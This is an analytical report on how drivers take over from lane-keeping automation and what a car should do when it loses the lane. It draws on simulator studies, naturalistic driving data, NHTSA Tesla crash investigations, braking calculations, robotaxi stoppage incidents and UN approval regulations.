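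At Level 3, drivers may get their hands back on the wheel sooner than they regain an adequate picture of their surroundings. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* cites studies in which regaining that picture took 3 to 20 seconds. Simple perception returns quickly, but understanding a complex situation takes longer. To steer within a lane, the driver needs to know only where the lines are and which way the car is pointing. Changing lanes to avoid something would require knowing much more about the surroundings.

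### How well people steer afterwards

A driver who has turned the wheel by 2° has taken over by most definitions but may not have good control of the car. According to TRL (2021), people seem to need time to recalibrate and may drift across lane boundaries in the first few seconds after a takeover. Pakdamanian and colleagues cite 40 seconds for stabilising the vehicle. At 108 km/h the car travels 1.2 km in that time, so even a 96 m patch would be far behind by the time the driver had stabilised the car.

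A driver's steering can remain less smooth than usual for the whole 40 seconds without taking the car over a line. The first seconds are more dangerous, especially at the end of a hold, when the car may already be half a metre from the middle of the lane. A hurried correction from there could take it across the lane and out on the other side.

How quickly and how well drivers take over also depend on different things. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) asked 57 drivers to take over nine times each on a simulated two-lane motorway with a speed limit of 100 km/h. Each request consisted of three beeps and a text message, and came 7 seconds before the car would have hit an accident ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task, and analysed 466 of the takeovers. They measured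 reaction times, the drivers' own ratings, and the path and movements of the car.

They then tried to predict performance from the driver's situational awareness and spare capacity. Situational awareness is how well the driver perceives and understands the scene and anticipates what will happen next. Spare capacity is the difference between what the driver can do and what the task demands. Drivers with better awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive responses, while spare capacity had more influence on the quality of the takeover.

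This suggests that a better alarm can shorten takeover time without much improving the steering that follows. To improve the steering, the car would have to make the task easier, perhaps by slowing down during the takeover or by transferring steering gradually. The experiment tested neither idea, and its drivers had to change lanes around an obstacle, which is more demanding than staying in a lane.

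Pakdamanian and colleagues also cite work in which takeover time and quality appeared to be independent, and attribute the lack of agreement to researchers using different time budgets. For a lane-keeping car, the most useful measure would combine time and quality by recording how far the car has strayed from the middle of the lane when the driver stops the drift, but few researchers report this.

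### Against 1.3 seconds of warning

If the car is travelling at 108 km/h and waits for five bad frames before sounding a takeover request, it reaches the patch 1.08 seconds after the request.

On a 36 m patch, a Level 2 driver with the average takeover time of 2.14 seconds begins to steer when the car is 32 m in, 4 m before the end. A Level 3 driver with the average time of 2.80 seconds begins about 15 m after the car has left the patch. With either driver, the car therefore has to steer itself across a short patch.

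On a 96 m patch, the driver has to take over before the far edge, because dead reckoning reaches its 4.0-second limit about 15 m short of it. The driver therefore has 3.75 seconds from the request to begin steering. The table shows estimates of how many drivers would do so in time, based on the averages from the meta-analysis and the log-normal spread calculated earlier. The estimates for surprised drivers use those averages multiplied by 1.35, a factor from earlier work on road design. Ansar and Farooq used it to convert an average response time of 2.63 seconds for an expected event into 3.55 seconds for an unexpected one.

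| Driver | Mean takeover time | Steers before the patch | Steers too late for the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, expects a request | 2.14 s | 12% | 8% |
| Level 3, expects a request | 2.80 s | 4% | 20% |
| Level 2, surprised | 2.89 s | 4% | 22% |
| Level 3, surprised | 3.78 s | 1% | 41% |

The percentages depend heavily on the assumed distribution, and a loud, urgent alarm might improve them. But they are calculated by counting the first turn of the wheel as success, even though the car would by then be close to the line and the driver would still have to stop the drift. If the hold ended at 80% of the lateral margin, more drivers would be late. It seems safe to conclude that hardly anyone would take over before the patch, and that a substantial minority would not be steering when the hold ran out.

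The car therefore needs another response ready at that moment, which is a reason to start slowing down while it waits.

### What simulators cannot show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who knew they were in an experiment. Of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis, only five used a real car. In 92 of them, the same people took part in several conditions, and the second takeover was about a second faster than the first. It is also hard to keep silent failures surprising. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator study of Level 2 supervision in which every automated trial contained a silent failure that steered the car towards a motorcycle. Participants had instructions to intervene when the automation behaved unsafely.

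Expectation probably makes the results too optimistic, but other features of a simulator have the opposite effect. A person who faces no danger may feel less need to hurry. In a simulator without a moving base, the driver also cannot feel the car begin to turn. Mole and colleagues note that this may have delayed their participants' responses.

Takeovers measured in real cars were faster. Using data on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, Liang and colleagues calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But the people in those cars were probably test drivers, whose job was to take over, so the result does not show that ordinary drivers are as quick.

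The trials are also short. Each Leeds trial lasted 15 seconds, and in Liang and colleagues' experiment the request came within a minute of the start. On the road, a driver may have supervised a lane-keeping car for an hour without having to do anything, and that hour could affect the takeover more than the design of the alarm does. Zhang and colleagues could not examine the effect of drowsiness or time spent in automation, because many experimenters had not recorded them.

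None of these researchers tested drivers with a road patch. A driver would probably see a dirty repair with lane lines still visible and know where to steer, so taking over would be easier than on an unmarked road. But because the road looks ordinary, the driver might also dismiss the request as a mistake or hesitate while looking for the hazard. The same uncertainty applies to shadows and faded markings. Yang and colleagues recorded production cars on real roads and found that lane position varied much more after moments when the lane keeping was in difficulty, the display gave no warning, and the driver was not in control.

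## Observation on public roads: how drivers respond when lane centring gives up

Researchers using simulators usually time the driver's response from an alarm, but on public roads the driver often acts before any alarm, and there may not be one. Road studies therefore have to start timing from a different event, which makes their timings hard to compare with simulator takeover times.

### Drivers who act before the car does

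Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, compiled 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems. The clips cover 364 drivers and 99 car models, mostly in North America. Equipment running software based on OpenPilot recorded all the clips. The car maker's own system was driving in about two-thirds of them, and OpenPilot was driving in the rest.

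Each clip runs from 10 seconds before the logged disengagement, when the system switches from on to off, to 10 seconds after it. Most of the takeovers had nothing to do with a failure. In 60% of the clips the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light or sign. Wang and Zhou removed these and the unclear cases, which left 6,206 takeovers while the car was simply keeping its lane or following another vehicle. They then calculated

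lead time = time of disengagement − time of the driver's first braking or steering.

A positive lead time means the driver began to act while the system was still on. This happened in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. The median lead time was 0.08 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 2.4 m.

Because braking commonly switches the system off, the 0.08 seconds is not a reaction time and probably depends more on how fast the software responds to the pedal than on the driver. In the other third of cases, the driver may have pressed a cancel button before braking, or the system may have given up by itself. Wang and Zhou cannot always tell which from the recordings. The cases where the system gave up by itself matter most for abstention, and nobody knows how many there are.

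The clips also can't show where the driver was looking, because they only include video of the road. Wang and Zhou point to an earlier project, MIT-AVT, which recorded 122 people over 511,000 miles. Other researchers have used recordings of everyday driving to study gaze and disengagement with Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise. Drivers start most takeovers themselves, so where they look before an ordinary disengagement probably shows more about how they prepare to take over than how they react to a surprise.

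### Steering after the switch

Wang and Zhou's results mostly concern braking. They examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, and calculated how soon the two would collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, the shortest such time in the five seconds after disengagement was lower than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, so the danger kept growing for about a second after the driver was in charge. Steering probably has a similar lag, as it did in the Leeds simulator.

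Wang and Zhou report that steering activity peaked after disengagement and stayed high for several seconds, while braking was brief. They do not report how far cars typically strayed from the middle of the lane, but they did search for dangerous cases. Of 4,014 takeovers with usable lane data, 253 (6.3%) had the car more than 0.85 m off-centre at some point within three seconds of disengagement. At 0.85 m off-centre, the car in the earlier motorway example would be about 11 cm over the line. Some of these cars may have strayed before the driver took over, which may be why the driver did so.

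Missing data are a bigger problem, since 31% of the 5,781 takeovers in this search had no usable lane position. A lane measurement counted only if confidence in the lane lines was above 0.5. Confidence falls when a car loses its lane, so the most informative takeovers here are also the most likely to be missing. Wang and Zhou also excluded lane shifts at roadworks from the main analysis.

Among 749 dangerous cases reviewed by eye, lane lines were hard to see in 58 and the road bent sharply in 122, while the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead in 323.

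### How often lane centring fails

Researchers have to record whole drives to find out how often lane centring fails. For *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), testers from the American motoring organisation AAA drove five recent cars for 1,708 miles (2,749 km) on motorways around Los Angeles. This took 80.9 hours, averaging only 34 km/h, because the test was about heavy traffic. The drivers pressed a button whenever the system behaved abnormally or unsafely, and staff then reviewed the recordings.

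| | Hands-on systems (three cars) | Hands-off systems (two cars) | All five cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 1,020 miles | 689 miles | 1,708 miles |
| Inadequate lane centring, once every | 8.4 miles (24 min) | 22.9 miles (64 min) | 11.3 miles (32 min) |
| Lane centring or cruise control switching off, once every | 21.7 miles (62 min) | 68.8 miles (193 min) | 30.0 miles (85 min) |

The cars centred themselves badly 151 times, and lane centring, cruise control or both switched off 57 times. Bad centring was therefore at least 2.6 times as common as lane centring switching off. In some of the 151 cases the car only drove off-centre, but in others it steered out of the lane towards other vehicles, and drivers intervened in 110 cases. On ordinary roads, cars that fail to abstain when they should may be a more common problem than cars that abstain.

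The two hands-off cars asked the driver to put their hands back on the wheel 126 times, or about four times an hour, and kept steering while they did so. AAA notes that this often happened where lane markings were worn or where the road curved at higher speeds. Over the same distance, lane centring or cruise control switched off 10 times, so at least 116 of the requests did not end in a loss of support. Manufacturers evidently sell cars that interrupt the driver this often in heavy traffic. In the earlier illustration of clustered false alarms, about 12 an hour lasted long enough to alert the driver, which is three times this rate.

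Hands-off systems did better on the same roads, possibly because they use detailed maps as a second source of information about the road. The test used five cars from five makers, so it cannot separate the effect of the maps from other differences between the cars.

AAA also observed that drivers can miss the icons and sounds that signal deactivation, particularly when they are looking at the road. A driver who is watching the road, as a Level 2 system requires, may therefore not know that the system has stopped steering.

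An older test gave a similar rate. AAA Mid-Atlantic's *New Automotive Engineering Research Finds 73% Of Performance Issues Were Related To Lane Centering* (2020) reports an issue every 8 miles over 4,000 miles of driving, which works out at one lane-centring issue about every 11 miles. The cars and the traffic were different, so the similar rates do not show that lane centring has failed to improve.

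If a driver met a working road patch once every 1,250 hours, as in the earlier example, there would be about 2,300 ordinary lane-centring faults for every patch at the Los Angeles rate. This suggests that drivers will learn what a lane alert means from worn paint and heavy traffic, and may respond to a patch in the same way.

### Steering that ended without the driver noticing

Crash files show what happened when drivers did not catch the problem in time. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed investigation EA22-002 into Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. Autopilot combines Autosteer, Tesla's lane centring, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front.

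NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators excluded 489 of them for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. In 111 of the remaining 467, the car left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains how this could happen. Autosteer resisted when the driver turned the wheel, and switched off if the driver used enough force. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept going with nobody steering. In 43 of the 55 of these crashes that investigators studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. This timing is plausible because a car pointing 1° off its lane at 108 km/h moves sideways at about 0.52 m/s, so it crosses the 0.735 m margin in 1.4 seconds and is 2.6 m off course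 after five.

These crashes matter for deciding when a hold should end. Many experimenters count a 2° turn of the wheel as a takeover, but a driver can turn it that far without intending to take control or realising that the car has handed it over. Other makers' systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. A car in a hold can't do this because it has no trusted lane estimate to resume with. It would make more sense for the car to check that the driver keeps steering before it stops steering itself, and to sound a clear signal when it stops.

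Another 145 cars left the road on wet or otherwise slippery surfaces. They had lost grip, so a better lane estimate would probably not have kept them on the road.

The remaining 211 crashes, in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, provide the best evidence about attention. In 109 of them, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was visible for at least 10. In the 135 incidents where investigators could check the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked only in the last second or not at all, and 78% steered only in the last second or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's driver-engagement checks at the time, so passing such a check does not establish that someone is ready to take over.

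None of this gives a crash rate. According to NHTSA, Tesla receives data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. A driver who noticed the drift and steered back would not appear in the files. The 43 cases show how quickly a crash can follow an accidental override, but not how often drivers recover from one.

### After the recall

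Tesla recalled the affected cars in December 2023. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the software update included larger alerts, closer to the driver's line of sight in some models, and a one-week Autopilot suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars had received the remedy by January 2026.

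It is unclear whether the remedy works. On the day NHTSA closed EA22-002, it opened a follow-up, RQ24009. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360 reports that NHTSA's tests found no difference in when driver warnings began. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed the follow-up.

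A newer investigation covers Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also needs constant supervision. In the crashes NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that about 3.2 million cars are under investigation. These crashes involved vehicles ahead rather than lane lines, but a lane-keeping car with a slow patch detector would fail in much the same way.

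Some drivers may be unable to respond to any warning. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* cites 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California, and its driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. According to Digital Trends, investigators have not confirmed that the system was active. Videos and single crashes don't show how often drivers fall asleep at the wheel.

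### Where roads and simulators agree

Both kinds of evidence suggest that drivers need time to steady the car after taking over, and that a dashboard symbol is a poor way to tell them the car has stopped steering itself.

Many of the people in the crash files had more than twice as long to respond as the simulator average of 2.14 seconds for Level 2 drivers. This is compatible with that average, because the log-normal spread calculated earlier implies that about 2% of drivers would take longer than 5 seconds even in a simulator, enough to produce many late responses among two million cars. The same distribution puts only about 3 responses in 10,000 above 10 seconds, so the 19 crashes with at least that much time more likely involved drivers who were not watching at all.

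The difference in how much practice drivers got is harder to reconcile. At the rate in the Los Angeles test, a driver would need about 103 hours in heavy traffic to experience as many cases of poor lane centring as each Leeds participant had steering failures, and most of those cases would be milder than the Leeds failures.

Drivers who brake or steer before the system switches off have often seen a reason to act, such as a slowing car ahead. A road patch might not give them that cue, because it can look like an ordinary repair.

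## Slowing and stopping: analysis and field evidence on minimal-risk manoeuvres

Some drivers respond late to a takeover request and some never respond, so a car that has lost its view of the lane needs a fallback that works without them. This is usually a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which EU rules define as stopping the car "in a safe condition". Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, avoid the word "safe" because the least risky option available may still be too risky to accept. Stopping in the middle lane of a motorway could be an example.

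### What the car must perceive

Stopping straight ahead needs the least perception, because the car points its wheels forward and brakes without using a lane estimate. The international standard for minimal-risk manoeuvres, ISO 23793-1, covers this stop, but the British standards body BSI considers it unlikely to be low-risk in many situations, according to its guidance. Brettin and colleagues go further and argue that stopping without analysing the surroundings should not count as a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

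Slowing down and continuing is not strictly a minimal-risk manoeuvre, since the car keeps moving. The car needs a lane estimate until the camera view returns or the driver takes over. If it stops in its lane, it needs one until it has stopped. To stop on the shoulder, it must also find the shoulder, check that it is free, and watch for traffic in any lane it crosses.

All of these manoeuvres except the straight stop depend on the lane estimate that the car has just stopped trusting. So the car must either steer by a hold while it brakes or get the lane from a second source, such as a detailed map combined with an accurate position.

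The second source of lane information has to fail in different ways from the first. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, recommend combining cameras, lidar and radar. They point to nuclear power plants, where vital safety systems needed components of different designs as well as extra copies to be reliable enough. A second camera feeding the same kind of network would probably make the same mistake about a road patch. Software can also share a fault. If the stopping function uses the corrupted lane estimate, the car will brake along the false lane. ISO 23793-1 treats the minimal-risk manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system, while Brettin and colleagues would give it to a dedicated system.

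### Braking from 108 km/h

At a constant deceleration a, a car travelling at speed v takes v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres to stop. From 30 m/s, that is 7.5 seconds and 112.5 m at 4 m/s², or 15 seconds and 225 m at 2 m/s². Both stops take much longer than the 2.5 seconds the car would need to cover the 40 m of clean road and the 36 m patch at constant speed.

The car would therefore be past the patch well before it stopped. Braking at 4 m/s², it leaves the patch after 3.2 seconds, still doing 17 m/s (62 km/h), and stops 36.5 m beyond it. At 2 m/s², it stops 149 m beyond it. In both cases it stops on road that its camera can read. Cancelling the stop once the view has returned would make more sense, especially since restarting is harder. Kröger and Brettin note that ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to be involved before a stopped vehicle resumes its trip.

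The 96 m patch is worse for a car that brakes hard. At 4 m/s², the car stops 23.5 m before the patch's far edge, so the patch still covers the road nearest the car.

A car that stops in a straight line from this speed is likely to leave its lane. If the wheels are 0.05° off centre, the car ends up about 2 m to one side after 112.5 m. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, it ends up 6.3 m from the middle of the lane, or 25 m if it brakes at 2 m/s².

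Dead reckoning does better, at least when the last trusted estimate covers the whole stopping distance. When the speed falls steadily to zero, the hold error at standstill is

e₀ + θv²/(2a) + bv³/(6a²),

where e₀ is the starting offset, θ the heading error and b the gyroscope bias. Halving the deceleration doubles the second term and quadruples the third. With the errors from the earlier example (0.1 m, 0.1° and 0.1° per second), the car stops 0.79 m off-centre at 4 m/s², about 5 cm over the line. At 2 m/s² it stops 2.5 m off-centre, mostly in the next lane or on the shoulder.

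### Slowing to 72 km/h instead

Slowing from 30 to 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds and 62.5 m. This helps because the hold error grows with the square of speed. At 20 m/s, a car with frozen steering on the 1,000 m bend reaches the lane line after 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds at 30 m/s.

The table compares the responses when the car steers by dead reckoning. The last column shows how far back a following driver must be to avoid a collision, assuming the driver is also travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² after 2.5 seconds.

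| Response from 30 m/s | Braking time and distance | Car touches the lane line after | Speed at that moment | Gap the driver behind needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | None | 4.0 s | 30 m/s | None |
| Slow to 20 m/s at 2 m/s² | 5.0 s, 125 m | 4.6 s | 21 m/s | 12.5 m |
| Slow to 20 m/s at 4 m/s² | 2.5 s, 62.5 m | 4.9 s | 20 m/s | 25 m |
| Stop at 2 m/s² | 15 s, 225 m | 4.6 s | 21 m/s | 12.5 m |
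| Stop at 4 m/s² | 7.5 s, 112.5 m | 6.1 s | 6 m/s | 75 m |

The hard stop keeps the car in its lane longest, but the driver behind needs a gap of 75 m, or 2.5 seconds, which is more than many drivers leave. Slowing gently to 20 m/s requires a gap of only 12.5 m and still adds more than half a second to the time the car stays in its lane.

That half second matters for a handover. If takeover times have the spread used earlier and braking starts after five bad frames, slowing at 2 m/s² reduces the share of drivers who respond too late from 8% to 5% at Level 2 and from 20% to 13% at Level 3. Slowing at 4 m/s² reduces it to 3% at Level 2 and 10% at Level 3. These figures are for drivers who expect a takeover request.

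If nobody takes over, slowing to 20 m/s at 4 m/s² increases the error at the far edge of the patch from 0.40 to 0.43 m for the 36 m patch and from 0.88 to 1.02 m for the 96 m patch.

### The traffic behind

Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, studied what happens behind a car that brakes for no visible reason. Their car is driven remotely and brakes when it loses its radio connection. Other drivers can't see that problem, just as they can't see that a lane-keeping car has no lane estimate.

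The study took about 186,000 starting situations from drone recordings of a straight city street with a 50 km/h limit. In each one, a car or van was following another vehicle. In the simulation, the vehicle in front braked to a standstill, and the one behind braked at 3.41 m/s² after a fixed reaction time. The table shows the share of situations that ended in a collision.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Vehicle in front brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Vehicle in front brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
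|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 6% |
| 2.0 s | 49% | 19% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 37% |

A second driver model, which brakes less abruptly, gave 86% and 83% at the longest reaction time. The researchers caution that these percentages are not crash rates. Many of the situations are successive frames of the same two vehicles, and the simulation doesn't account for how often a connection fails. The simulated drivers also never swerved, and their vehicles had no automatic emergency braking. When both vehicles could brake at 6.5 m/s² and the driver reacted in 1 second, the second model gave 10%.

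The comparison between the columns is more useful than the percentages themselves. Gentler braking prevented many of the collisions, but the researchers point out that it also lengthens the stop and makes the car more likely to leave its lane. They did not simulate steering. The best deceleration for a lane-keeping car therefore depends on how well it can hold the lane and how close the traffic behind is. A car with a rear-facing radar could measure that distance and brake harder when the road behind is empty.

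A stopped car can also be hit by drivers who were not following it when it stopped. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs a gap of 187.5 m to avoid a stationary car, but only 37.5 m to avoid one moving at 20 m/s. If the driver does not brake, the speed difference at impact is 30 m/s in the first case and 10 m/s in the second, so hitting the stationary car involves nine times as much energy. Hazard lights help, but a lorry in between can hide them until it changes lanes.

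Leaving the lane disrupts other vehicles less than stopping in it. In simulations for *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), the remaining vehicles closed the gap sooner when a faulty vehicle moved out of its lane than when it braked there. The available deceleration largely determined the stopping time and distance, because moving sideways took less time than braking. A stop on the shoulder may therefore take little longer than one in the lane, if the car can find the shoulder.

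### What British officials concluded

The British government examined in-lane stops when deciding whether to let drivers look away from the road while using automated lane keeping systems. These were Level 3 systems for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. If the driver ignored a takeover request, the car would stop in its lane with its hazard lights on.

The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2020), warned that such stops could cause congestion and increase the risk of a collision. The collision risk was a problem for approval because one proposed test required a car to avoid putting itself in a position where it would cause a crash. Stopping on a motorway carriageway was also illegal except in cases such as a breakdown or an emergency.

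The department proposed to exempt drivers from prosecution when the system stopped without justification, but not when they had ignored a takeover request they were able to answer. It hoped that the threat of prosecution would make drivers take over, so that the car would stop by itself only in rare cases, such as when the driver was incapacitated or the system had failed severely.

The UK government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021) reached much the same conclusion. It describes a vehicle stopping in lane as a risk to traffic approaching from behind, and the manoeuvre as the "final option" when the driver does not respond. Neither document measures the risk, but officials were worried about a car doing at most 60 km/h in slow traffic, and the same stop from 108 km/h is likely to be more dangerous.

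### When robotaxis stop

Most recorded cases of automated vehicles blocking traffic involve robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver. The cases here show what can happen after a car stops itself, though none involved a road patch.

The largest incident followed a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that affected more than 137,000 customers and disabled traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by Fast Company, many of the cars froze instead. Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to clear about 60 cars from the road by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

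Waymo's cars can normally request help from remote staff, but so many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up. Any fallback that relies on outside help has this weakness when a single cause affects many cars. Bad lane markings could cause the same problem on a smaller scale, since every car with the same software may trigger its fallback at the same spot.

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected other cases from public records and news reports. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In 2024 several pulled over during a storm in Austin, Texas, but still partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026 one stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin and got in the way of an ambulance crew. The storm case shows that shoulder stops carry risk too, because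 a car can leave its lane and still stop in a bad place.

A stopped car can also become harder to move. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that some Waymo cars ran out of battery while idling in holiday gridlock in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes another case, in which a woman called the police after 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at a junction.

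These cases are hard to turn into a rate. GSMinfo puts the company's fleet at more than 4,000 cars making about 500,000 paid trips a week, so the blackout was an exceptional day. The cases also come mainly from city streets. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, and that the company then suspended interstate driving across the country. The records are therefore good evidence that stopped cars obstruct traffic and emergency services, but they provide very little evidence of how often someone hits a car stopped in a motorway lane.

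A car with lane centring has one advantage over a robotaxi because somebody is in the driver's seat. Most drivers could move the car within seconds of realising what had happened. But if it stopped because the driver is asleep or ill, it may stay there as long as an empty robotaxi would.

### Whether stopping should be the default

Tandon and colleagues argue that the usual reasoning about minimal-risk manoeuvres leaves out other people. Stopping seems cautious whenever the car is uncertain, because a car that moves less has fewer chances to hit something, but their cases show that other people cannot always cope with a stationary vehicle. The researchers want automated vehicles to understand police gestures and spoken instructions, and to accept guidance from remote staff.

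Their evidence is uneven. One case involves a robotaxi driving without headlights, and another involves a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine. They also cite a pedestrian trapped under a car as an example of harm from a sudden stop, but according to their own table the car dragged the person, which suggests the movement caused at least some of the harm. Their remedies would do little for a lane-keeping car at 108 km/h, which has a few seconds to act and nobody at the roadside to direct it.

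The case for stopping is strongest when the hold is running out and no driver has responded. Brettin and colleagues (2025) consider it unreasonably risky for a vehicle to carry on with nobody driving, even though their simulations show how dangerous braking can be. The earlier table supports them. A car that keeps its speed crosses the lane line at 30 m/s, while one that has braked at 4 m/s² from the start crosses at about 6 m/s, with less than 4% of the kinetic energy. Braking risks a rear-end crash, but a car that keeps its speed is certain to leave its lane at full speed unless the camera recovers or someone takes over.

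Kröger and Brettin take a position between these two. They list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal-risk manoeuvre, including poor markings and a heavily soiled road, and treat what to do after stopping as a new decision. On a motorway, they regard a stop on the hard shoulder as usually the least risky and a stop in a traffic lane as usually unsafe. A car stopped in a traffic lane should therefore move as soon as possible, either back into traffic or slowly to the shoulder. But a faulty car might swerve into the next lane as it moves, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start. Moving is less urgent on slower roads. Their analysis is based on reasoning and on brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants, and they say that the risk levels in their diagrams are only illustrative.

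### Driving only where the car can stop

Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not operate on a road it can otherwise handle if its minimal-risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable position. That could rule out automated driving on a motorway without a hard shoulder.

Brettin and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for vehicles that a person can drive remotely. Operators usually decide where to allow remote driving by measuring the mobile network, but no network is completely reliable. The researchers would instead allow it only where the vehicle can perform an adequate minimal-risk manoeuvre without a connection. In their example, the automated system can drive in dry weather and the remote driver can also handle rain. Neither may operate in snow, because the vehicle could not stop itself properly. This approach relies on equipment in the vehicle, which engineers can test,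 rather than on an unbroken connection.

They accept that the vehicle may cross the boundary without detecting it. They also concede that a system able to stop the vehicle safely without human help would amount to Level 4 automation, which is a demanding requirement for a fallback. They have not tested their proposal on a vehicle.

A lane-keeping car could apply the same principle through its speed. If it trusts its lane estimate for a distance d ahead, it can stop within that distance from any speed up to

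v = √(2ad).

With 100 m of trusted lane, the car can stop from 102 km/h if it brakes at 4 m/s² and from 72 km/h at 2 m/s². With 40 m, those speeds fall to 64 and 46 km/h. Dead-reckoning error sets a separate limit, because the car must also stay within the motorway margin while it stops. With the errors used earlier, that limit is about 105 km/h at 4 m/s² and 68 km/h at 2 m/s².

Under this rule, the car would slow gradually as the markings faded, instead of braking suddenly after losing them. Following drivers would have more time to adjust, and the car would already be going more slowly if it had to stop. But it would also slow for any repair or shadow that shortened its trusted view. With certificates that fail on about a fifth or more of clean pictures, it might rarely reach motorway speed.

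## Approval rules: what a car must do when it loses the lane

For Level 3 cars, matching speed to the trusted view is already close to a legal duty. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems, limits speed to what the car's sensors and the current conditions allow. A separate rule, *UN Regulation No. 171* (2024), covers Level 2 systems. The vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe writes both. Countries that apply these rules, which do not include the United States, require a manufacturer to get approval before it can sell a car with such a system.

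The rules show what regulators find acceptable, not whether it works. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, includes reports of the sessions where officials negotiated the latest version of Regulation 171. In January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked much the same. The chair of the drafting group replied that each version adds new uses and is not meant to correct safety problems in older ones. The chair of the parent committee said the committee would welcome safety data, but neither chair's reported answer includes any.

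### Level 2: stand-by and a message

Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer sets system boundaries, which are measurable limits beyond which the system may not work as intended. When the system detects that it has passed a boundary, it must notify the driver immediately and go into stand-by, where it produces no steering or speed commands. It must end its assistance in a way the driver can control. The manufacturer must also prevent rapid switching between stand-by and active mode, which an attacker might try to cause.

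The duty to notice the problem is weaker. UNECE writes "shall aim to" instead of "shall" for results that a system may not always achieve. Boundary detection is one of these, so a car that misses a road patch has not necessarily broken the rule. A manufacturer that declares a boundary its system cannot detect must convince the approval authority that this does not affect safe operation. That would be hard to argue for misleading road surfaces in general.

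A hold fits awkwardly into this scheme because a car steering by an old lane estimate is still producing steering commands, so it is not in stand-by. A manufacturer could present a short hold as part of ending assistance controllably. It could also keep the system active beyond the boundary, which Regulation 171 allows if the manufacturer describes how the car then behaves and stays safe. In both cases the approval authority would have to accept the argument, and there is no stated maximum duration.

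The ban on rapid switching more or less requires a persistence filter, because isolated false abstentions would otherwise keep sending the system into stand-by.

Regulation 171 lets the manufacturer choose a visual, audible or haptic signal (one the driver can feel), or a combination, to suit the circumstances. A dashboard symbol alone could therefore be enough for an ordinary boundary, even though drivers respond more slowly to purely visual signals and sometimes miss them.

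### How steering support may end

A separate paragraph on sudden loss of steering support applies when the system reaches its boundary conditions, the driver is not steering, and a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking unintentionally. The system must then keep assisting as far as possible and warn the driver with a visual signal plus a sound or vibration. The paragraph is clumsily worded and might instead treat the absence of steering input and the crossing of the line as separate cases.

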